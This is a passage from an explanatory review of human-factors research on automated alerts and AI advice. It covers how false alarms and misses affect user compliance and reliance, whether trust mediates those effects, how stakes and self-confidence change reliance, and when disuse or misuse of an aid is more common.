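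The threshold also affects how intrusive an alert should be. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiment with equal numbers of false alarms and misses, spoken alerts gave pilots a much higher d′ than visual ones (2.14 against 1.37) without harming their tracking. In the experiment with more false alarms, the benefit almost disappeared (3.41 against 3.34), and tracking was slightly worse with spoken alerts, though both differences were only marginally significant. An aid that alerts often may work better with a visual signal, as long as users can see it from where they normally look. The visual alert in these experiments lit up the whole border of the traffic display.

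The wording of an alert may also help. A low-threshold baggage aid could display "check this bag" instead of "weapon detected", which is more accurate when most alerts are false. The second experiment by Rice and McCarley suggests that people may then count fewer of those alerts as mistakes. Designers should not make false alarms less noticeable just to hide them, but they can make misses easier to see, for example by listing both kinds of error in the same report. Showing misses will probably lower reliance, which is appropriate if users had been relying too much on silence. Where several aids share a display, each alert should identify its source. The aid that raises the most false alarms is a good one to fix first, because people may then respond better to the others too.

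## Whether trust is what makes users follow

False alarms make users less likely to comply, and misses make them less likely to rely. In Lee and See's model, both changes come from a loss of trust. Users see errors, think less of the aid, trust it less and so follow it less. If that is right, designers can change what users do by raising or lowering trust, and can use a trust survey to spot misuse or disuse before an accident. If errors affect behaviour in some other way, the survey may mislead them. For example, a redesigned display could raise an aid's trust scores while users went on ignoring its alerts.

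### Testing whether trust carries an effect

Researchers test this with mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through some third factor and a part that doesn't. Suppose that extra false alarms lower compliance by 25 percentage points and trust by 2 points on a ten-point scale. Among users who experience the same false alarm rate, each additional point of trust goes with 5 percentage points more compliance. Then:

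effect through trust = 2 × 5 = 10 percentage points

remaining effect = 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points

Here trust mediates part of the effect. A designer who restored users' trust without reducing the false alarms could expect to recover about 10 of the 25 points of lost compliance. If, at the same false alarm rate, more trusting users complied no more than less trusting ones, the part of the effect that runs through trust would be zero, however far trust had fallen.

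The calculation assumes that trust affects behaviour and not the reverse. Users who rate their trust at the end of a session may be explaining what they just did. For example, someone who ignored most alerts has a reason to report low trust. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) cites Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that people come to trust automation because they depend on it. Researchers can rule this out by measuring trust before the behaviour they analyse, as Srinivasan and Thomason did when they compared users' trust after one problem with their switching on the next problem.

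Measuring trust before compliance doesn't rule out a common cause. A user who believes that 90% of alerts are right may both trust the aid and comply with it because of that belief. Trust and compliance would then be correlated even if trust had no effect on compliance.

### False alarms, misses and risk

Several studies that measured trust before behaviour had failed to confirm that trust was a mediator. Chancey examined the question again in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, and Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2015) published the work as a journal article. Forty-four participants flew a simulator while responding to a warning system. Everyone used a 90% reliable version and a 60% reliable version. The system was prone to false alarms for some participants and to misses for others.

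Trust explained part of the effect of reliability on how often participants agreed with the system, but not its effect on how quickly they reacted. Trust also did not explain the effects of error type on agreement or speed.

In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) repeated the design with 88 participants and added a comparison between high and low risk. Participants rated their trust on Lee and See's three bases: performance, process and purpose. The false alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance. When they analysed the bases of trust and the risk groups separately, Chancey and colleagues found this mediation only under high risk and only through trust in the system's purpose.

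Trust did not mediate the effect of misses on reliance. A study can miss mediation because it is too small, so the researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis to compare how well explanations with and without mediation fit the data. The data favoured the explanation without mediation.

Earlier researchers had proposed two kinds of trust: trust in alerts, which produces compliance, and trust in silence, which produces reliance. Chancey and colleagues rejected this account because reliance changed with the miss rate, but trust did not explain the change. Users may simply learn to check the gauges more often after a miss.

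In their explanation, trust matters only when the operator faces a salient choice about whether to follow the aid and following it involves some risk. Chancey's (2016) dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, describes the second condition slightly differently, as a recognised risk in *not* depending on the aid. An alert meets the first condition because it interrupts people and calls for a response. Silence usually doesn't meet it, because an operator can rely on a quiet system for an hour without deciding to. The second condition fits Lee and See's definition of trust, which applies only where a person is vulnerable. However, nobody in a flight simulator is in physical danger, so "high risk" in this experiment means only higher than in the other group.

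In the high-risk group, however, false alarms also affected reliance through trust in how the system worked, although they had no overall effect on reliance. A second, opposite effect could have cancelled the first. The result could also have arisen by chance, because the researchers tested three bases of trust, two behaviours and two levels of risk with roughly 22 people in each combination of risk and error type.

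*The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025) later reported the same main pattern in a mediation analysis of the drone experiment by Jackson and colleagues. Trust mediated the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance. The imperfect aids in that experiment were all 70% reliable, and Yamani describes such error rates as unrealistically high.

In the drone data, both kinds of error lowered trust about equally. Trust may therefore explain why people comply less with a 70% reliable aid than with a perfect one, but not why they comply less when the errors are false alarms. Likewise, in the 2015 experiment, trust mediated some of the effect of reliability but none of the effect of error type. Moving the threshold without improving the detector mostly changes the type of error, so a trust survey could easily miss the effect on users.

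### When beliefs about alerts predict more than trust

Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, found that trust did not mediate even compliance. They used the simulated chemical plant described earlier, with PPVs from 0.1 to 0.9 and no way to check an alert. The set-up and number of participants (56) match the first of four experiments that Manzey and colleagues reported in 2014, so the two papers probably draw on the same data.

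After the practice block, participants estimated how many correct and wrong diagnoses the system had made, which gave each person's perceived PPV. They then worked through two 13-minute blocks and, after the first, rated their trust in the alerts. Wiczorek and Manzey analysed how often people responded to alerts in the second block, so trust was measured before the behaviour.

Perceived PPV correlated with the response rate at 0.65 and with trust at 0.30, while trust correlated with the response rate at 0.35. A researcher who looked only at the last figure might conclude that trust guided behaviour. But people who thought the alerts were accurate tended both to trust them and to respond. The standard regression formula removes this overlap:

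effect of trust at equal perceived PPV = (0.35 − 0.65 × 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.17

part of the 0.65 that runs through trust = 0.30 × 0.17 ≈ 0.05

The other 0.60 is a direct link between what people believed about the alerts and how often they responded. With 56 participants, an effect of 0.17 isn't reliably different from zero, though the study could have missed a modest effect.

Trust ratings were lowest at a PPV of 0.5 and somewhat higher at 0.1, where nine in ten alerts were false. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that participants were rating how predictable the alerts were. An alarm that is nearly always wrong is predictable, and a person can handle it by ignoring it. If participants understood "trust" this way, a high rating could go with either very high or very low compliance, and a linear analysis would understate the connection between trust and compliance.

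They also point out that people who can't compare alerts with the underlying data have little chance to learn how the system works, so their ratings can't reflect trust in its process. Without that knowledge, people may simply have judged whether responding was worth the time it took from their other task.

This result may be compatible with Chancey's. Participants in the chemical plant study faced a clear choice at every alert, but the most they could lose was a bonus of up to 8 euros, so by Chancey's second condition, trust should have mattered little. The two studies also started from different variables. Chancey and colleagues varied the actual error rate, while Wiczorek and Manzey's mediation analysis began with participants' beliefs about it. If those beliefs are the main influence on whether users follow alerts, trust can appear to mediate the effect of errors in a study that doesn't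 measure beliefs separately.

### Seventeen army aviators

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found no sign that trust and use are more closely linked in trained operators than in students. It tested 17 active-duty US military aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes, handling communications, system monitoring, target tracking and resource management at once. An automated system could take over any of the four tasks, and it was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

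Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they filled in another about their trust in this system. Those who generally trusted automation more also trusted the system more. Neither measure predicted whether they turned the automation on or how long they left it running.

The task and the workload predicted use of the automation better than trust did. Aviators switched it on without prompting in 87% of trials for managing resources and 75% for tracking, but only 37% for communications and 35% for system monitoring. They were more likely to accept a prompt to use it when they reported a higher workload. Using the automation improved their scores but didn't make the work feel easier, possibly because they kept watching it.

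"Compliance" usually means responding to a warning, and "reliance" means treating silence as a sign that all is well. Ranes and colleagues use the terms differently. In their study, compliance means turning on the automation after a prompt, which appeared when performance on a task dropped, and reliance means the total time the automation was running. An aviator who declined a prompt was therefore turning down help, and the results are better evidence about handing over work than about responding to alerts.

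The sample is also too small to show that trust is irrelevant. With 17 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between the general questionnaire and use were 0.3, a simple test would detect it only about one time in five. The aviators answered the questionnaire about the system after each trial, so their answers couldn't establish that trust affected use in that trial. They also used the 70% and 90% reliable automation about equally, so reliability had no clear effect on use that trust could have mediated.

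### How closely trust and behaviour go together

Pooling studies helps with small samples. Patton collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they complied with, relied on or used automation. The weighted average was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with six people. One of the higher figures from a larger sample was 0.45, for compliance in a ship-avoidance task.

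Measurement error weakens any correlation, but it probably doesn't explain one this low. Even if 30% of the variation in both the trust ratings and the behaviour were noise, the corrected correlation would be only about 0.21.

Patton's figures, sorted by behaviour, fit poorly with Chancey's account. All nine correlations labelled "reliance" are positive, and they average about 0.20 when weighted by sample size. The ten labelled "compliance" average about 0.16, and four are negative. If trust mattered for alerts and not for silence, the compliance figures should be clearly higher. The comparison is rough, because studies define the terms differently and Patton notes that one study reported a significant correlation for reliance but gave no figure for compliance, where the correlation was not significant. A correlation also doesn't show that errors affect behaviour by changing trust. Still,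 these figures are a reason not to conclude from two experiments that reliance is independent of trust.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) likewise found a "quite low" average correlation between the two. It also found that, in experiments that varied an aid's reliability, higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased dependence. So trust and dependence can both rise when an aid improves, even though the users who trust a given aid most are not necessarily the ones who follow it most.

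Trust and use may also diverge when an aid gets worse. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and concluded that drops in trust often don't bring matching drops in use. Their main evidence is a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which people who saw an AI make errors lowered their trust ratings more than their use of its advice. In another of the six, describing a situation as risky affected stated trust more than behaviour. Most of the others didn't measure behaviour after an error.

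When trust and use change by unequal amounts, a designer can't read the change in use directly from the change in trust. Trust may still affect use, because a trust rating and a rate of use have no common unit. In the worked example, trust had a real effect, even though a loss of 2 points out of 10 on the trust scale lowered compliance by only 10 percentage points. After a bad week, a designer who sees low trust scores may not realize that people are still following a faulty aid.

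Studies of AI advice sometimes find a stronger link between trust and following the advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, found a correlation of about 0.43. Participants who trusted the AI more also tended to use the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29), and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and how much people monitored automation, but that average comes from three correlations, two from the same 35 people and the third from six people.

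The table turns these correlations into a prediction a designer might want to make, on the assumption that both measures follow bell curves. Guessing would then be right half the time.

| Behaviour | Correlation with trust | Chance that a user with above-average trust is also above average on the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on automation (Patton) | 0.15 | 55% |
| Responding to alerts in the chemical plant (Wiczorek and Manzey) | 0.35 | 61% |
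| Following AI fact-checks (*Show me the evidence*) | 0.43 | 64% |
| Monitoring automation (Patton) | −0.31 | 40% |
| Using the evidence behind a fact-check (*Show me the evidence*) | −0.29 | 41% |

None of these is good enough to identify which users will ignore an alert or accept a wrong one. But the last two rows suggest that trust affects checking, which matters for the third view. If people check less as their trust rises, raising trust in an imperfect aid could remove a safeguard even where it hardly changes how often they agree with it.

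Trust predicts use so poorly partly because people also consider how well they could do without the aid. Someone who rates the aid at 5 out of 10 and their own ability at 3 has more reason to use it than someone who rates the aid at 7 and their own ability at 9. In Patton's experiments on managing a warehouse and detecting hostile ships, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. Perceived workload also mattered, as it did for the army aviators.

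### What this means for trust surveys

A designer who uses a survey should ask about specific beliefs, for example "How many of the last 20 alerts do you think were right?" The answer can be compared with the record, and it is closer to what guided people in the chemical plant than a general rating of trust. The same question about periods without an alert will often get a different answer. Asking users how well they would do without the aid helps to interpret both answers.

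Questions about someone's general tendency to trust are less useful. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* concludes that a standard questionnaire on this tendency doesn't accurately predict whether people will comply with an AI, but that their early compliance does predict their later compliance. If an aid is already on trial, a log of how users respond to the first few dozen alerts will therefore probably predict their later compliance better than a questionnaire, and it takes none of their time.

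The dispute over mediation matters more for some design choices than for others. Showing users an aid's true PPV should help whether beliefs affect behaviour directly or through trust. The gossip about false alarms that Lee and See describe, which changed how quickly people responded, could also have worked either way. Making an aid more likeable is less promising, because it can improve decisions only if the added trust changes behaviour and happens to match what the aid can do.

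*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) offers some evidence on this from a conversational AI that varied in warmth and in how far it tailored its answers to the user. Of the kinds of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted whether people followed it. They found no evidence that warmth or tailoring changed decisions by affecting trust. With every version of the AI, between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approving a proposal to rejecting it after the conversation.

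## What users do when they have something to lose

People consider what they stand to gain or lose by following an aid, as well as how much they trust it. In most of the experiments described so far, participants lost only a few points or a small bonus for a wrong decision. Larger potential losses could make people follow an aid more often, because they want support or want to share the blame, or less often, because they check its advice more carefully. The payoffs also affect which advice is useful, since an aid adds little by recommending betting, treating or braking when that is already the better choice.

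### Betting on basketball

In *Knowing When to Pass*, Elder, Canfield and colleagues (2022) asked people to decide for each game whether to bet that their basketball team would win, and paid them according to how well they did. One group had a highly reliable AI that recommended betting or passing, another had a less reliable AI, and a control group had none. Compliance here means betting when the AI recommended betting, and reliance means passing when it recommended passing.

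The recommendations improved performance, although participants gave them too little weight. With the highly reliable AI, participants made more accurate decisions, had a higher d′ and relied more on advice to pass. But they were no more likely to comply with advice to bet, and their general willingness to bet, measured by c, did not change. Probability matching fitted only their compliance with the less reliable AI.

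Elder and colleagues point to the payoffs, which rewarded risk-taking. People already had good reason to bet, so the AI's advice was mainly useful when it was against betting. Suppose, for illustration, that a winning bet adds 2 points, a losing bet subtracts 1 and a pass leaves the score unchanged. Betting then gains points on average whenever the chance of winning is above 1/3. If the team wins half its games, someone with no other information should bet every time, and will earn 50 points over 100 games. The table adds an AI that recommends betting on half the games and is right 80% of the time.

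| AI's advice | Games | Wins | Points from betting on all of them | Best choice | Gain over always betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 50 | 40 | +70 | Bet | 0 |
| Pass | 50 | 10 | −20 | Pass | 20 |

The whole gain comes from the advice to pass. If a win earned 1 point and a loss took away 2, the best policy without the AI would be never to bet, and the same 20-point gain would come entirely from the advice to bet.

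The example also suggests why reliability mattered so much for reliance. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, the team would still win 40% of the games on which it advised passing. That is above the break-even rate of 1/3, so betting on those games would still pay, and a user with no other evidence could ignore the AI.

### Advice that goes against the default

Advice would generally have the most room to change a decision when it opposes what the user would otherwise do. Someone who would bet on 90% of games without advice can bet at most 10 percentage points more often when advised to bet, but up to 90 points less often when advised to pass.

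This is an inference from one study. Elder and colleagues used payoffs that favoured betting and did not compare them with payoffs that favoured passing, so the pattern could have another cause. For example, people may like betting on their own team whatever the AI recommends.

If the rule is right, the two kinds of advice should have similar effects when neither choice is favoured. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) used such a task in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Eighty students judged from the length of bars whether products were faulty. Half the products were faulty, both errors cost the same, and the aids made as many misses as false alarms. Compliance and reliance did not differ reliably, which fits the rule, though a study of this size could have missed a modest difference.

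A stricter test needs a task in which people often decline to answer. In five experiments, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six hard questions about films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline any question. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In the first two experiments, people without the AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask it declined 6% and 3%. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, people declined 35% of the questions without the AI and 1% with it.

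The advice therefore led people to answer nearly all the questions they would otherwise have left blank. But even without the AI, most people answered most questions. The AI also supplied both an answer and a reason to give one, and it never advised anyone to decline. Comparing advice to answer with advice to decline would require an AI that sometimes recommended leaving a question blank.

Advice can be too weak to change a decision even when there is room to change it. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) models experts for whom missing a disease is three times as bad as a false alarm. These experts accept contradicting advice more readily when it suggests disease than when it suggests health, because they should act whenever the chance of disease is above 25%. Advice that contradicts a positive diagnosis therefore has to bring the chance below 25% to justify doing nothing. An AI trained to suit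 these experts almost exclusively advised them to change negative diagnoses to positive ones.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people revised their beliefs more when an AI contradicted an extreme prior belief. This is encouraging for advice against a strong default, but even a large change in belief may not move someone past the cut-off for changing their decision.

In most alarm work, dangers are rare and users hold back by default. Under the rule above, only the alert can change their decisions, though silence can still free their attention for other work. A designer can find the default by recording what users do without the aid, and should then take the most care in testing advice that opposes it.

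### Risk with a human and an automated adviser

Two older studies looked at how risk affects people's choice between a human adviser and an automated one. In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* (Lyons and Stokes, 2011), 40 people chose routes for a simulated military convoy. A human aid gave them explicit guidance, and an automated map provided other information. Participants followed the human less when the risk of attack was high, although their stated intentions to depend on the human or the automation did not differ. Lyons and Stokes took the behaviour as a sign that people depend more on automation when risk is higher.

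*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) questioned this conclusion. In the earlier study, each participant had faced every level of risk, and the human adviser's recommendations may have been inconsistent across levels, so participants could have been reacting to the adviser as well as the risk. The study also had a small sample and did not measure trust.

In one study, 126 students each chose once among three routes. The map favoured one route, an intelligence officer on video favoured another, and neither favoured the third. Students who thought the situation riskier trusted the officer more, but perceived risk had no clear relationship with trust in the map. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less.

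This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because Pearson and colleagues asked students how risky the situation felt but did not vary the risk, and they analysed trust rather than which route students chose. The students also rated both advisers after choosing, so someone who had just followed the officer had a reason to rate the officer highly. Together, the two studies don't firmly establish whether risk makes people favour automation.

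Conflicting advice can be fatal. Pearson and colleagues describe a mid-air collision in 2002 between a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. The automated systems told one pilot to descend and the other to climb, but the second pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Airlines usually require pilots to respond to collision-avoidance warnings, which settles such conflicts in advance.

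### Higher stakes and AI advice

There is a good theoretical reason to expect higher stakes to reduce misuse. Working out an answer takes effort, and people who want to avoid it may accept advice that is worse than their own judgement. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give the condition under which this pays:

accept the advice if P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β)

P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a person who makes the effort is right 80% of the time, the effort costs 1, and the reward and penalty add up to 10. The advice is then worth accepting if the AI is right at least 70% of the time. If the reward and penalty are ten times as large, that threshold rises to 79%.

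The film questions provide some support. In three of the experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and did neither if they declined to answer. In the experiment that reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with money at stake asked the AI for advice an average of 4.5 times out of six, compared with 5.3 for the others. The participants with money at stake were also right more often (16% against 11%).

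The improvement was small. People with money at stake and access to the AI declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people with the same stakes and no AI. Answering raised expected earnings only if the chance of being right was above 50%, so people with the AI would have earned more on average by declining every question. In another experiment with stakes, people with the AI were right about half as often as those without it, but reported an average confidence of 74, compared with 38.

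*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found that people misused an AI more when the stakes were higher. Fifty-two people diagnosed a fictional bone disease from X-rays of virtual creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. For one group, the disease was mild, and a bonus of £1.50 would shrink if accuracy fell below 75%. For the other, the disease was life-threatening, and a bonus of £4.50 would start to shrink below 90% and disappear at 75%. Everyone received £4.50 in the end. The high-stakes group took longer over decisions with the AI but was no more accurate, and made more mistakes when the AI was wrong.

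This is surprising because the high-stakes group had more reason to question the AI. Someone who always followed it would score 70%, enough to keep about two-thirds of the smaller bonus but none of the larger one.

Johnson suggests that people under pressure deferred to the AI because they found it hard to verify their own judgement. In line with this, extra time doesn't seem to have helped them. In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer was associated with about three times the odds of keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong. Johnson says the high-stakes group deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but the published estimates for that group imply almost no relationship between time taken and deference.

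The study is small, and the typical participant in both groups gave the task the top rating for importance. The manipulation may therefore have changed the bonus more than it changed how much participants felt was at stake. In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Raising the Stakes* (2024), performance pressure led people to use AI advice more appropriately when looking for fake reviews.

These findings may be compatible if higher stakes make people try harder, but the extra effort helps only when it can reveal whether the recommendation is right. In Holstein's formula, a higher reward makes effort more worthwhile but doesn't raise P_H. This is a hypothesis, because none of these experiments varied both the stakes and how much users could learn by looking more closely. If it is right, warning users that a decision is important will do little good unless they also have evidence they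 can check.

What the organisation rewards may also matter. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify distorted images and tested two bonus schemes with the same maximum pay. Both rewarded correct answers that participants worked out themselves. Offering the bonus on every image led some people to pursue it at the expense of accuracy. Offering it only when the AI's confidence was low reduced misuse and improved joint performance.

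People may also worry about how they look to others, and *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) tested how this concern affects the use of AI. The treatment reduced how often people followed the AI by 4.5 percentage points, even though they knew it was 85% accurate. When they substituted their own answers, they were right only about 25% of the time. Each rejected recommendation therefore lowered the chance of a right answer by about 60 points, which accounts for the 2.7-point overall drop in accuracy (0.045 × 60). People could also follow an aid less in workplaces where following it looks lazy or incompetent.

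A friendlier aid may not make users more likely to follow its advice when the risk is high. In *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su found that trust in an AI's competence predicted adherence to its advice at both low and high risk, but trust based on a sense of care predicted adherence only at low risk. The 227 participants read stories about somebody else's problem. The high-risk stories also had an older main character, so age may explain part of the difference.

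### Self-confidence and the weight people give advice

A common explanation for disuse is overconfidence. In this theory, people use an aid when they trust it more than themselves. Patton's experiments supported the theory, but Wiczorek and Meyer's study of faulty products did not. The students in their study first judged 60 products alone, with an average d′ of 1.8, and later 200 with an aid that was either better or worse than they were. Half the students learned after each decision whether they had been right.

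The table shows compliance and reliance as shifts in the students' threshold. The best shift comes from the decision rule for users who have their own evidence, assuming that the users' errors are independent of the aid's.

| Aid | Feedback | Compliance | Reliance | Best shift | Joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (d′ = 2.6) | Yes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Good (d′ = 2.6) | No | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
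| Poor (d′ = 1.05) | Yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Poor (d′ = 1.05) | No | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Without feedback, students with the good aid shifted their threshold only about half to two-thirds as far as they should have, a clear case of disuse. Feedback brought the average shifts close to optimal and raised joint performance almost to the level of the aid alone, but it did not change students' trust ratings.

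Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that students misused the poor aid, because their joint d′ was lower than what they had achieved alone. The table casts some doubt on this, since shifts of the observed size should have raised d′ to about 2.0. On average, then, students don't seem to have given the advice too much weight. They may have tired over the longer block of trials, or looked at the bars less carefully once they had help.

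Self-confidence did not predict compliance, reliance or joint performance. On average, students trusted the good aid about as much as they trusted themselves, although it was much better than they were. They trusted the poor aid less than themselves but still gave its advice some weight. Trust after training predicted reliance (a correlation of 0.31) but not compliance, the reverse of what Chancey's account suggests.

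Wiczorek and Meyer hypothesize that people treat the aid as a teammate, so they feel they should contribute to the task even when the aid is better, and make some use of its help even when that help is poor. The study didn't test this idea, but if it is right, designers could help by specifying who decides which cases. A quality inspector could then leave clear-cut products to the machine and judge the doubtful ones, without feeling obliged to contribute to both.

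### When disuse is more common than misuse

Expert trivia players in a competition also left some good advice unused. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 of them competing in teams with AIs. On bonus questions, each team gave its own answer, saw the answers of two AIs and then gave a final answer. Teams were right 43% of the time at first and 81% after seeing the AIs' answers, compared with 59% for an AI picked at random.

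When a team was wrong and an AI was right, the team failed to adopt the right answer 3.7% of the time (disuse). When a team was right, it switched to an AI's wrong answer 1.5% of the time (misuse). These percentages have different denominators; per 1,000 questions, the published accuracy figures imply roughly 14 cases of disuse and 6 of misuse. Both errors were much more common when AIs agreed with each other or with the team. If one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer about 60% of the time. If both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own right answer more than 10% of the time.

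A wrong answer to a bonus question carried no penalty. In another part of the game, the AIs could answer on their own, and a wrong answer could make the team lose 5 points and its chance at the question. Teams could mute an AI to prevent this. Gor and colleagues compared the timing of these decisions with a policy that had perfect foresight. Misuse was more common here, since 73% of muting decisions came too late and 18% too early, though the early ones were further off, by nearly ten questions on average. Some delay was unavoidable, because teams had to see an AI make mistakes before they knew it was weak. The default probably also contributed to the delay, since an AI kept answering until somebody muted it.

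A little arithmetic shows when each error will be more common. Suppose that people can't tell right advice from wrong and switch to the aid's answer equally often in either case. Let r be the share of disagreements in which the aid is right and the person wrong, and s the share in which the person switches. If one of them is always right:

disuse = r × (1 − s)

misuse = (1 − r) × s

Disuse is more common than misuse whenever the share of disagreements in which the aid is right (r) is greater than the share in which people switch to its answer (s). If the aid is right in 80% of disagreements and people switch in 60%, disuse occurs in 32% of disagreements and misuse in 12%. If the aid is right in only 40% and people still switch in 60%, disuse falls to 16% and misuse rises to 36%. Better AI therefore makes disuse more common relative to misuse, unless people also switch more often. The trivia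 AIs used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which today's models far surpass.

Other studies show that people can rely on AI advice too little or too much. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023), 201 people identified plants and animals in photographs. AI advice raised their accuracy from 36% to 54%, but the AI's first choice was right 59% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people who used a poor AI lie detector without knowing its quality did worse than they could have on their own. *Expertise matters* found that people were less likely to follow sports-betting recommendations from an AI than from a human, because they thought the AI had less expertise.

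The less common error may be the more harmful one. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that misuse is worse than disuse for community health workers. A worker who rejects a right answer can fall back on training, supervisors and peers, but accepting a wrong answer may mean giving the wrong dose. If each case of misuse did three times as much harm as a case of disuse, the 12% misuse in the example above would do slightly more harm in total than the 32% disuse.

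For a baggage screener, whether disuse or misuse is more dangerous depends on the advice. The screener can let a bomb through by ignoring a correct alert (disuse) or by accepting a wrong "no threat" (misuse). A designer therefore needs to count disuse and misuse separately for each kind of advice, and weight each by the harm it does, before trying to make people follow the aid more or less.

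## Whether more information helps users reject wrong advice

Designers can give users more information to help them follow right advice and reject wrong advice. A display might show how often the aid is wrong, how likely it is to be wrong this time, or how it reached its advice. A useful display widens the gap between how often users follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. A display that only makes users follow more advice, right or wrong, reduces disuse but increases misuse.

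### Following more advice or choosing better

Suppose an aid gives advice on 100 choices and is right in 80 of them. Each choice has only two options, so anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. The table compares four users.

| Advice the user follows | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of all advice | 56 | 6 | 62 |
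| 90% of all advice | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| 85% of right advice, 40% of wrong advice | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| All advice | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The second user does better than the first only because the aid is usually right. The third user follows less advice than the second (76 pieces instead of 90) but makes six more correct decisions by rejecting most of the wrong advice.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, separate how much people depend on an AI from how well they pick out its errors. If a user can't tell right advice from wrong, then on average:

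share of decisions correct = a × f + (1 − a) × (1 − f)

Here a is the aid's accuracy and f is the share of its advice that the user follows. If the aid is right more than half the time, the result rises with f. A display that merely persuades users to follow the advice will therefore look helpful in an experiment, even if users learn nothing about when the aid is wrong.

Schoeffer and colleagues use two imaginary displays to show that users can reach the same accuracy whether they reject all of an AI's wrong advice or none of it. The AI is right 70% of the time. Without either display, users follow half its advice at random and are right 50% of the time. Each display raises this to 60%, but users follow 43% of the right advice and none of the wrong advice with one, and 86% of the right advice and all of the wrong advice with the other.

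A user with good judgement may still not beat the aid. The third user in the table rejects 12 pieces of wrong advice but also 12 pieces of right advice, and so matches someone who follows everything. This aid gives right advice four times as often as wrong advice, so to beat it, a user has to reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which they reject right advice. Anyone who follows less than 60% of the advice can't beat the aid, even if all the advice they follow is right. These calculations treat misuse and disuse as equally harmful.

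### Telling users the error rates

Users can't tell from an error rate which piece of advice is wrong. At best, it helps them decide how far to follow alerts in general and silences in general.

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested disclosure with 70 adults who searched sonar images for underwater mines. Half the images contained a mine, and an aid drew a box around anything it classified as one. The aid was right about 83% of the time at both settings. In 100 images, the low setting produced 6 false alarms and 11 misses, and the high setting produced 12 false alarms and 5 misses. The researchers told half the participants which setting was in use and what its false alarm rate was.

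The informed participants trusted the aid more. They also kept roughly the same threshold for reporting a mine at both settings, while the others reported mines more readily when the aid raised more false alarms. But the information didn't make them better at telling mines from harmless objects. After some practice, participants were right 84% of the time without the aid, compared with 81% and 82% with it. If their errors were independent of the aid's, perfect use of the advice would have raised their accuracy to about 90%.

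The false alarm rate given to informed participants may have been part of the problem. The researchers told them to expect false alarms on 24% of trials at the high setting, but false alarms actually occurred on 24% of the images without a mine, or 12% of all images. To judge an alert, participants needed the proportion of alerts that were correct (the PPV), which was 0.79, and they couldn't work it out without the hit rate.

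The type of information students had about an aid's accuracy mattered a good deal in *Not All Information Is Equal*, a 2020 experiment by Du, Huang and Yang. Students did the same joystick and surveillance-photo tasks as in Schuler and Yang's study. Some knew the aid's overall accuracy, some its hit rate and correct rejection rate, and some its PPV and NPV. Schuler reanalysed the data from 60 of the students. The table shows results from the second half of the session with the less accurate of two aids. The hit rate and correct rejection rate come from the counts of the aid's errors.

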